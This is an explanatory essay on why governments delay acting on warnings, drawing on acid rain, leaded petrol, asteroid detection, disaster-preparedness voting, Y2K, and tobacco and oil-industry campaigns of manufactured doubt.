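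Some of the saving was due to luck. Congress had deregulated the railways between 1976 and 1980, and the cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half. Schmalensee and Stavins report that this accounted for about a third of the early emissions cuts. Trading helped plants take advantage of the cheaper coal, while a law requiring scrubbers might have prevented them from doing so. Chan, Chupp and colleagues calculate in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* that the programme saved only about $200 million in 2002 compared with a uniform limit on emission rates.

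The benefits of cutting sulphur dioxide were a bigger surprise than the costs. In 1990 some economists expected the two to be about equal, but later estimates put the benefits at $59 to 116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 to 2 billion. Governments had acted on a warning about fish and trees, but more than 95 percent of the benefit came from people breathing cleaner air, because sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that kill people. Lakes and forests recovered much more slowly than expected.

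### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and filling stations began selling petrol containing it in 1923. Cars released the lead as fine particles, which people breathed in or swallowed with dust. Lead permanently harms the development of children's brains. In adults it raises blood pressure and contributes to heart disease.

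Leaded petrol harmed workers first. In 1924 tetraethyl lead poisoned a group of men at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, 80 percent of them had convulsions and five died. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who warned in April 1925 that lead poisoning among the public would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

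The manufacturer suspended sales of leaded petrol, and the US Surgeon General held a one-day conference on 20 May 1925, which left the decision to a committee of experts. The committee examined about 250 men in Ohio over several months. In January 1926 it reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might still prove harmful and asked the government to keep studying the question. Sales resumed that year. The government did not carry out the studies, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most research on the subject.

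Two scientists did much to change that. The first was Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth by measuring lead in meteorites, and had found lead contamination everywhere in the process. In 1965 Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Doctors had assumed these levels were normal because they were common. Samples of old snow from Greenland later showed that lead pollution had risen most steeply after 1940.

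The second was Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician who measured lead in the milk teeth of Massachusetts schoolchildren. In 1979 he reported that children with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, and behaved worse in class. None of the children had symptoms of lead poisoning. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* describes a 1990 review in which Needleman and a co-author combined twelve later studies and found the same pattern. The lead industry disputed the findings.

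Regulators had begun trying to limit lead in petrol before Needleman's study. The EPA first proposed limits on health grounds in February 1972, and had trouble finding scientists who would support them in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The agency argued that the law let it act without conclusive proof. It adopted limits in 1973, and a federal court upheld them in 1976. Most new American cars from 1975 also needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean their exhaust gases.

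In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in leaded petrol from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1 by the start of 1986. Refiners could trade lead rights with one another, which saved about $250 million a year and became a model for sulphur trading. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

The average American's blood lead fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990. Food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans during those years, so the cut in leaded petrol was not the only cause. Blood lead fell more abruptly in Shanghai, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. The city began phasing out leaded petrol in 1997, when 57.8 percent of its children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The share fell to 25.7 percent a year later and 5.8 percent by 2006.

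Poorer countries took much longer. In 2002, when the evidence was no longer in serious doubt, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. Many needed money and technical help to upgrade their refineries, and local oil dealers and lead producers resisted. A UN campaign helped 86 countries switch to unleaded petrol, and Algeria became the last to switch in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Some light aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

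### Was the 1925 warning used?

The delay did enormous harm. A study by Michael McFarland and colleagues, cited in *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to leaded petrol, or about 2.6 each. More than 170 million of them had childhood lead levels above those doctors considered worrying at the time. UNEP says that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves the world $2.45 trillion each year. UNEP's figures are less certain because they extend findings from a few well-studied countries to the rest of the world.

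Officials in 1925 had some excuse for allowing leaded petrol. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that laboratories could not routinely measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s, and *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence of IQ loss at fairly low exposures to 1979. But officials knew that lead was a poison and that the lead additive had just killed workers. Blending alcohol into petrol also reduced knocking. They could have required the makers to show that the additive was safe, or at least paid for the research their own committee requested.

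Counting from Patterson's warning in 1965 instead, the United States took eight years to set its first limits and twenty to remove most of the lead from petrol. That is close to the pace of the ozone treaties. By this measure the government used the later warning fairly well, though the arrival of catalytic converters also helped.

Henderson's prediction about leaded petrol came true, but his warning did not lead regulators to act. They acted in the 1970s because of new evidence and new cars. Their action protected everyone born afterwards, which was much better than doing nothing, but it could not undo the harm to people who had grown up in the meantime. Each year of delay in banning lead harms another group of children.

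### Searching for asteroids

An asteroid a kilometre wide would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. One 140 metres wide could devastate a region. In 1980 a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In 1992 scientists convened by NASA published the Spaceguard report, which recommended a systematic search for dangerous objects.

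The case for searching for asteroids relied on a calculation of average deaths. In 1994 the astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated that an impact capable of killing a quarter of humanity happens about once in 500,000 years. With fewer than six billion people alive at the time, that averaged nearly 3,000 deaths a year, though almost every year would have none.

In 1994, astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. Within days a congressional committee asked NASA for a plan to find threatening objects. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached that goal around 2011, about three years late. None of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

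Astronomers find asteroids by photographing the sky repeatedly and looking for points that move against the stars. They then calculate the asteroids' orbits, and nearly all of them turn out to be harmless for the foreseeable future. The few dangerous ones can be found decades before they would hit, when a small push is enough to make them miss Earth.

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020, but did not provide the money. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not afford a new programme. By the deadline it had found about 40 percent. By late 2025 astronomers had found about 45 percent of the estimated 25,000 asteroids the law covers, and had catalogued more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes.

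NASA's main hope for finishing the search is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that can detect dark asteroids by their heat and search closer to the Sun than ground-based telescopes can. Its designers first proposed it in the mid-2000s, but it repeatedly lost competitions for funding, including one in 2017 to two scientific asteroid missions. NASA approved construction in 2022 at a cost of about $1.2 billion, and in 2025 was aiming for a September 2027 launch. The telescope should find two thirds of the 140-metre objects within five years and help reach 90 percent in a little over ten, which would be almost two decades after the legal deadline.

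### Deflection and a false alarm

On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. DART weighed a little under 600 kilograms and was travelling at about 6 kilometres a second. Dimorphos took almost 12 hours to complete an orbit. NASA's minimum goal was to change that time by 73 seconds, and the crash shortened it by about 33 minutes. Rock thrown off by the impact pushed the asteroid like exhaust from a rocket, which made the total push several times stronger than the collision alone.

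Early warning makes deflection much easier. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second shifts its position by about 3,000 kilometres over ten years, and often further because the length of its orbit changes too. With twenty years' notice, half that change in speed would be enough. With a few months' notice, no spacecraft of this kind could move a large asteroid far enough, and people could only evacuate the area.

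The asteroid 2024 YR4 was a real test of the warning system. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. It was about 60 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city but too small for the 2005 law to cover. By February 2025 the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 had risen to 3.1 percent, the highest ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, but less than a week later the estimate was close to zero.

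The probability rose and then fell because new observations narrowed down where the asteroid could be, not because astronomers had made a mistake. Early observations leave a long strip of places where the asteroid might be in 2032. More observations shorten the strip, and while the Earth is still on it, the Earth takes up a larger share. The probability therefore rises until the strip no longer includes the Earth, and then falls sharply. International networks issued alerts as planned, and astronomers turned large telescopes, including the James Webb Space Telescope, towards the asteroid.

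### Why nobody fought the asteroid search

Surveying asteroids is anticipatory prevention, which means acting on a forecast before the harm is visible. No asteroid had killed large numbers of people in recorded history. But the collision with Jupiter helped the effort, as did a 20-metre asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people. NASA's yearly budget for this work rose from about $4 million in the 2000s to $40 million in 2014 and more than $150 million by the end of the 2010s.

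Even the higher figure is small for a government. DART cost about $325 million in total. Astronomers could do much of the search with existing telescopes and methods, and once they know an asteroid's orbit well, they need to check it only occasionally. The United States could also do most of the work alone, and protecting Americans was enough to justify the cost even if other countries benefited without paying.

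No industry causes the asteroid risk, and responding to it did not require anyone to close a factory, pay more for petrol or give up a product. The astronomers who gave the warning stood to gain telescopes and jobs from the response, and the engineers who built the spacecraft stood to gain work. The main objection was to deflecting asteroids. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a country able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it, but they still supported the search for asteroids.

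But the asteroid search had few determined supporters for the same reasons it had no opponents. No voters were falling ill, and politicians lost nothing by postponing a telescope. Congress set a deadline 15 years away, and for most of that time NASA lacked the money to meet it.

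## Why do governments that have been warned hold back?

Powerful opponents only partly explain why governments fail to act on warnings. The search for asteroids ran years behind schedule even though nobody lobbied against it. Free-riding, the best-known cause, explains fewer cases than people tend to assume, and domestic conflict over who pays often matters more. Voters also seldom reward politicians for preventing disasters, and most politicians leave office before the danger arrives.

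### Ten countries with shared air

Suppose ten countries share the same air. A country that cuts its pollution pays 4, and the cleaner air is worth 1 to each of the ten. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 4, so each ends up 6 better off. A country that cuts alone receives 1 and pays 4, so it ends up 3 worse off.

| Other countries that cut | Result for a country that cuts | Result for a country that does not |
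|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 |

Each of the ten countries is better off by 3 if it doesn't cut its pollution, whatever the others do. All ten governments can work this out, so none of them cuts, and each misses the gain of 6 it would have had if they all had. This can happen even when every government fully believes the warning and cares a great deal about the future. AI developers face a similar problem if they would slow down only when their rivals did.

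A treaty can change the result. If staying out costs a country more in lost trade than the 3 it gains by not cutting, it is better off joining. The trade limits in the Montreal Protocol worked roughly this way. Members can also threaten to stop cutting if anyone cheats, so that a country that cheats gains 3 in the first year but loses 6 in every later year. This works only if the others are willing to carry out the threat, and the members of the Kyoto Protocol kept to their targets even without the United States.

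A country gains by acting alone once the cost falls below 1. At a cost of 0.5, each country gains 0.5 even if no other country cuts, so countries hardly need a treaty. Cheap solar power has moved part of climate policy in this direction. A country with an unusually large stake can also gain by acting alone. If its own cut is worth 5 to it, it will pay the cost of 4 whatever the others do, as the United States had reason to do about ozone. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, observe that countries supply such shared benefits most easily when one dominant country or a small group leads. They see no such group for climate change, since the two largest emitters, China and the United States, produce only about a third of the world's emissions.

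Many warnings do not involve free-riding. A national stockpile of masks mainly protects the country that buys it, so free-riding cannot explain why Britain did not fully act on most of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. Nor can it explain why American filling stations sold leaded petrol for seventy years, since the lead mainly harmed Americans.

### Who pays at home

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that free-riding does not explain much about climate policy either. In their view, a country's policy depends on domestic conflict between those who would lose from cutting emissions and those who would gain. The free-riding theory, they reasoned, predicts that governments will adjust their efforts to what other governments do, and will do little until a treaty restrains free-riders. They reviewed the record and found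 support for neither prediction.

Several facts fit their argument. Finland, Norway and Sweden taxed carbon before any treaty limited emissions. The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice as presidents changed, although each inauguration left the country's share of the costs and benefits much the same.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that standard models of free-riding imply neither prediction, so the tests can't show whether free-riding matters. The ten-country example supports them. Each country in it does best by not cutting emissions, whatever the others do, so it has no reason to match their efforts. If some countries gain more from cuts than others, those countries will make any cuts that benefit them more than they cost, with or without a treaty. The theory therefore predicts some action, but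 too little. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, still argued that the evidence for free-riding is missing.

*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) offers a more direct test, using experiments on how people in ten major emitting countries responded to foreign governments' climate pledges. Only unconditional pledges raised support abroad, although people who worried mainly about free-riders should have preferred pledges to cut emissions on condition that others did too. But the experiments measured public opinion, not the views of the governments that negotiate. A working paper by the political scientist Justin Melnick takes a middle position, in which some countries free-ride while others follow the leaders because they learn from them.

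Free-riding can explain why the world as a whole does too little, but it does not explain well why countries with similar stakes behave so differently, as Britain and the United States did over CFCs. Treaty penalties do little about opposition from domestic industries. A government has to compensate those who would lose from the change, outvote them or build up an industry that profits from it. Meanwhile, the losers may fund campaigns to cast doubt on the warning.

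### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured how disaster spending affected the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up federal spending over the three years before an election, separating relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there was higher than usual, after allowing for national swings and disaster damage.

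Healy and Malhotra found that spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but they detected no such effect for spending on preparedness. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. The federal government also spent far more on relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

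Yet preparedness was a much better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 percent more on it over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. The extra spending came to $6.7 million and the avoided damage to $49.4 million, so each dollar spent saved about $7.37 in that cycle. Flood defences keep working after that, so they also estimated later savings. Assuming that such projects lose 6 percent of their value each year, and discounting later savings by 4 percent a year, they put the total saved at about $15 per dollar spent.

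The $15 figure is often repeated, but it is uncertain. Statistical error in the damage estimate alone gives a range of about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

One reason for the pattern may be that people like receiving money. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would also reward preparedness money paid to individuals, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending took that form.

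Later research has challenged the idea that voters do not care about preparation. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed Americans and found large majorities in favour of spending more on prevention, even if it meant less relief or higher taxes. Respondents also preferred hypothetical candidates who spent on prevention to those who spent on relief. Gilens and colleagues draw on an earlier survey in which Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino asked people to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparation. By Healy and Malhotra's figures, the federal government gave preparation about 6 percent.

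People can favour prevention in a survey without paying for it, and the sample was not random. But Gilens and colleagues also collected American ballot measures on disaster prevention and found that these measures, which committed real money, passed as often as others.

Both findings can be true if voters value preparation but rarely hear about it. Voters can read on a ballot paper what they would be paying for, but few people choosing a president know what the government has spent on their local flood defences. Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study, reports that state legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than about preparation. Legislators who believe that have little reason to publicise preparation.

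In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' share of the vote held up 1.9 points better in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the places could explain the gap. If the programme was responsible, governments could win some credit for preparation by making it more visible.

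### Distant dangers and short terms

Discounting makes distant harm look small. At 4 percent a year, preventing $100 of harm thirty years from now is worth $31 today, and at 7 percent it is worth $13. Some discounting is reasonable, because money invested elsewhere would grow in the meantime. Discounting causes neglect when people care less about later harm merely because it is later. It is uncertain how much they do this in public matters. Gilens and colleagues cite a 2007 study which found that people discounted uncertain future consequences much less, if at all, in environmental policy than in their own finances, but they also cite contrary research.

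Healy and Malhotra found little sign that voters were impatient in this sense. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Voters also gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term than for other preparedness projects, even though it was clear which president deserved it. The voters were "myopic" in that they rewarded spending only after a disaster had struck.

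Politicians have their own reasons to wait. British officials put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3 percent a year. Over a five-year parliament that comes to 14 percent, so a health secretary who neglected the danger had an 86 percent chance of reaching the next election without a pandemic starting. One who prepared would spend the money now and probably leave the benefit to a successor.

Short terms in office make neglect tempting, but they cannot fully explain it. Members of the US House of Representatives face election every two years, yet they passed the acid rain law of 1990, most of whose effects came much later. Several communist governments in Eastern Europe neglected acid rain even though they had no elections to fear.

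Attention also fades within a single generation of officials and voters. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began to strengthen the city's levees. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and Hurricane Katrina arrived in 2005. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. (The second poll's figure counts only first choices, so the real drop was smaller.)

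### The year-2000 bug

A successful response can make the original warning look false. The year-2000 bug, or Y2K, arose because programmers had saved expensive computer memory by writing years with two digits. In 2000 a computer might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate debts, ages or expiry dates. Computer specialists had discussed the problem since the 1980s, but their employers were slow to listen. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, cites a May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations in which 70 percent of computer managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 percent of senior managers. Only 8 percent of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

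Then auditors began to demand assurances that essential systems would keep working in 2000, and governments set up task forces. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put United States spending at about $100 billion. Only minor faults occurred on 1 January 2000, and television commentators soon decided that the public had been duped, according to a later Slate article.

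The committee judged that the spending had been necessary. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, agrees that the danger was real and points to failures in tests. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. Other tests found fewer problems. Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three. Forecasters had expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machines to fail, but by late 1999 tests suggested that only 0.001 percent would.

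In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had taken the same view before 2000, points to those who did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems, yet it had no serious trouble. Small firms and schools that had made no preparations had no serious trouble either. Quiggin says that for most systems, waiting and fixing whatever broke would have been enough.

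The Senate committee offered another explanation for why the countries that started late avoided trouble. It suggested that they did more in the last two months than outsiders realised, and worked faster because they could learn from the countries that had started early. Some set their clocks back. Quiggin asks why Australia did not do the same, if it worked so well. But countries can learn from others' repairs only if others make them first, so the late starters may have been free-riding here too.

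Y2K repairs to banking, payroll and industrial control systems were probably worthwhile, but checking fax machines and microwave ovens probably wasn't. Nobody knows how much was spent on each, because neither the American nor the Australian government published a serious comparison of costs and benefits. The economist Quiggin observes in *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, that hardly anyone has changed their mind. People who doubt the next warning can therefore cite Y2K as a false alarm, and defenders of the Y2K work cannot prove them wrong.

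Y2K also shows that institutions can do too much about a warning. Managers had more reason to advise checking everything than to advise waiting, which would earn them little credit for the savings and a lot of blame for any failure. If they had everything checked and nothing went wrong, they could credit the repairs. Each firm also stood to suffer from its own faulty computers, and everyone knew the date. The Canberra Times reported that Australia's Treasury thought the known date gave firms time to plan.

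### What more time would change

Extra warning time helps most when a response involves a lot of work. Firms that had taken Y2K seriously in 1990 could have corrected many programs as they replaced them, instead of bringing programmers out of retirement at the end. Extra time can also reduce domestic conflict. A government that decides early to end coal power can let existing plants wear out, which costs their owners and workers less than sudden closure. Both benefits depend on an early decision, which a longer warning period does not guarantee.

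More time does not by itself solve the free-riding problem. The ten countries have no more reason to cut emissions alone in the thirtieth year than in the first, unless someone has used the time to make cuts cheaper or to negotiate a treaty with penalties. Time alone also does not persuade an industry to accept a loss, and it may give the industry longer to organise opposition.

A longer warning period may even make voters and politicians less likely to act. If a danger is thirty years away, seven American presidential terms will pass before it arrives, and each president can leave the expense to the next. Public interest in New Orleans's levees faded within three years of a catastrophe. Governments can counter this tendency to delay by setting intermediate deadlines, provided they also commit the money, which Congress failed to do for the asteroid search. The Y2K deadline was harder to ignore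 because nobody could postpone it and managers knew they would still be around to take the blame.

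## How much delay did tobacco and fossil fuel companies cause?

Tobacco and oil companies publicly disputed findings that their own scientists accepted, and this delayed government action on smoking and climate change. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total delay. The best measurements cover individual delays, such as a report held up for two and a half years. Governments that faced little organised denial were often slow too, so the companies' campaigns explain only part of the slow response.

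### What the cigarette companies knew

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published large case-control studies, which compared the smoking habits of people with lung cancer and similar people without it. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill interviewed 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and 709 patients with other illnesses. Only 0.3 percent of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 4.2 percent of the other men. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found a similar pattern in the United States. In 1953 they and a colleague reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice caused cancer.

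That December the heads of nearly all the big American cigarette companies met with Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, at the Plaza Hotel in New York. There they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The firm's founder, John Hill, had persuaded them that paying for science would serve them better than avoiding it.

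On 4 January 1954, the tobacco companies published an advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. The text, reprinted in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*, said that researchers did not regard the mouse experiments as conclusive. The companies promised to help pay for research into smoking and health.

Many independent scientists would have agreed in 1954 that it was still an open question whether smoking caused disease. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the federal judge Gladys Kessler (2006) dated the scientific consensus to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she found that the companies had privately recognised the growing evidence before then, while jointly denying any link between smoking and disease. They continued to deny it long after 1964. Kessler ruled that they had defrauded consumers in most of the ways the government alleged.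 The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that she rejected the charge that they had deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market. In 2009 an appeal court upheld the companies' liability.

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon began studying the greenhouse effect in the late 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the accuracy of its forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, mostly with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

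Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the warming that followed, and counted it as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain the difference. By this test, 10 of the 16 projections were accurate, or 63 percent. Some graphs showed several projections for different levels of emissions, and counting each graph or table only once made it 10 of 12, or 83 percent. A second test allowed for uncertainty about how much carbon dioxide people would emit, and gave 75 percent by either count. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C a decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

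The company's public statements were very different.

| Question | What company scientists concluded | What the company said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Do fossil fuels warm the planet? | Yes, and no projection allowed for zero warming | In 2000, that science could not confirm any significant warming from fossil fuels |
| When will the human effect be detectable? | Around 2000, give or take five years | In 2004, that uncertainty still limited judgements about the human role |
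| Can climate models be trusted? | Their own had about the same margin of error as independent ones | In 2013, that the models were "not competent" |

Two of the three authors disclose that they have given expert advice to people suing oil companies. Other researchers can check the calculations because the documents are public.

Exxon's knowledge shows that the company was dishonest, but not that governments lacked information. Exxon's scientists knew about as much as scientists elsewhere, who were publishing their results. The Charney report came out in 1979, and five of the 12 company documents containing projections were published papers. Governments did lack an admission by the largest American oil company that the scientists were right. DuPont's change of position on CFCs suggests that such an admission could have mattered.

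### How companies manufactured doubt

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced manufactured doubt, the practice of making settled findings look unsettled, from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

Companies usually began by funding research. The tobacco companies paid for respectable work on other possible causes of cancer, such as heredity and viruses. The results were often sound, but each one gave the companies another reason to call the cause of lung cancer complicated. The funding also put them on good terms with scientists who might later testify for them. The lead industry had similar influence over research on leaded petrol.

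Companies could then demand certainty before anyone acted. Scientists always have open questions, so a company could point to real gaps in knowledge without telling an outright lie. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described this approach in a 1972 memo, which SourceWatch quotes from the court's opinion. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". A 1988 Exxon memo similarly advised the company to emphasise the uncertainty in climate science.

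A handful of eminent scientists could make doubts sound more convincing than executives could. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, helped the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds distribute about $45 million for medical research. He also co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which in 1989 published a report blaming global warming on the sun. Oreskes and Conway concluded that Seitz and his allies cared less about the money than about resisting government regulation, which they saw as a step towards socialism.

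Journalists then spread the doubts by trying to cover both sides fairly. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. In 53 percent, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was natural. Readers could easily conclude that scientists were evenly split.

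The campaigns only had to give smokers who wanted to keep smoking, and politicians who wanted to wait, a respectable reason to do so. They did not have to convince anyone that cigarettes were safe or that the climate was stable. Public health groups could seldom respond the same way because, as the European Environment Agency points out, sponsoring research and organising criticism of other people's research is expensive.

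It is not always clear which plans the companies carried out. An oil industry plan leaked in 1998 aimed to make uncertainty about the climate part of "conventional wisdom". The industry said the plan was only a proposal and never went into effect, according to The Guardian, though campaigners believe that a similar effort succeeded. The companies' arguments have since shifted mostly to lost jobs and higher energy prices, according to PBS's *Climate disinformation continues to leave a mark as world gets hotter*. From the 1990s, the oil industry also paid economists to estimate the cost of climate policies, using models that left out the benefits.

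### Measuring the delay

The clearest case of delay concerns second-hand smoke. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris, with help from a congressman, used political and administrative tactics to hold up an EPA assessment of the smoke's risks. They put the delay at two and a half years, until December 1992.

It is harder to say how much longer people smoked because of the whole campaign. American adults smoked an average of about 3,900 cigarettes each in 1952 and 3,500 in 1954, so the early warnings seem to have had an effect. Smoking then increased again to a peak of about 4,300 in 1963, the year before the Surgeon General's report. If the companies were responsible for the whole rebound, they delayed the decline by about ten years. That is probably too high, because nicotine is addictive and many smokers had switched to filter cigarettes in the belief that they were safer.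 (The companies encouraged that belief too.)

British officials were also slow to act on what they knew. A panel set up by the health ministry concluded in November 1953 that smoking was linked to lung cancer and probably caused it, but the ministry did not publish the panel's report. Tobacco taxes brought in a large part of the government's revenue.

The most careful estimate for climate policy concerns a single bill, Waxman-Markey, which would have extended emissions trading, already used for sulphur, to American greenhouse gases. The bill passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but did not pass the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it.

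The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated which companies stood to gain or lose from the Waxman–Markey bill. They checked whether each company's share price rose or fell as the betting odds of the bill passing improved, according to emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*. They then compared these expected gains and losses with what the companies spent on lobbying. The expected winners spent more in total, but the expected losers' lobbying was more effective. Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 percent, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. They estimated the expected climate damage from that drop at $60 billion.

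Congress did not pass a climate law on a similar scale until 2022, about 12 years after the bill died. As a rough estimate, lowering the bill's chance of success by 13 percentage points therefore added about a year and a half of expected delay. But Meng and Rode measured the effect of all lobbying, including honest arguments about cost, and did not measure how two decades of manufactured doubt had already affected public opinion. The bill might have started with a much better chance than 55 percent if voters had not heard for years that scientists disagreed.

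A 2017 experiment gives some idea of that effect. Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, which raised their estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. Other participants also saw a misleading petition that claimed to have the signatures of more than 31,000 dissenting scientists, and their estimates hardly changed. But the researchers measured the effect straight away, and people can change their minds about what scientists think without changing how they vote.

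### Slow countries without much denial

Some countries with little manufactured doubt were also slow to cut emissions, which suggests that it was not the main cause of delay. Norway taxed carbon early, and its politicians have rarely disputed climate science. Yet by 2023 its domestic emissions were only about 9 percent below their 1990 level, and it was still a major exporter of oil and gas. Organised denial was also rare in Japan, where emissions in 2013 were about a tenth higher than in 1990, partly because the country had shut down nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident.

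By 2023 the European Union's emissions were more than a third below their 1990 level, while American emissions were only slightly below theirs. Some of the European decline came from the collapse of communist industry. The United States also produces a great deal of cheap oil, gas and coal, which gives companies more reason to fund denial and politicians more reason to oppose cuts even if they accept the science. This makes it hard to separate the effect of denial from the effect of having so much cheap fuel.

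American politicians had objections that did not depend on doubting the science. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The industry encouraged these objections with advertisements attacking a treaty that would leave out China and India, but it did not invent them.

Governments also lacked cheap substitutes for fossil fuels. Nuclear power was available, and France built many reactors after the 1973 oil crisis, but solar and wind power were expensive until the 2010s. If oil companies had been honest about climate change in 1990, solar panels would still have been expensive, but governments might have found it easier to pass the subsidies that eventually made them affordable.

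Manufactured doubt also failed in some cases. The physicist Fred Singer questioned the science of acid rain, ozone loss and global warming, but the United States passed strong laws on the first two. Doubt probably works best when acting on a warning would be expensive, because it gives people a reason to do what they already prefer. On this evidence, the campaigns may have delayed climate policy in the United States by several years, and action on smoking perhaps by longer, but they account for much less of the delay in other countries.

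### ExxonMobil's reply and the lawsuits

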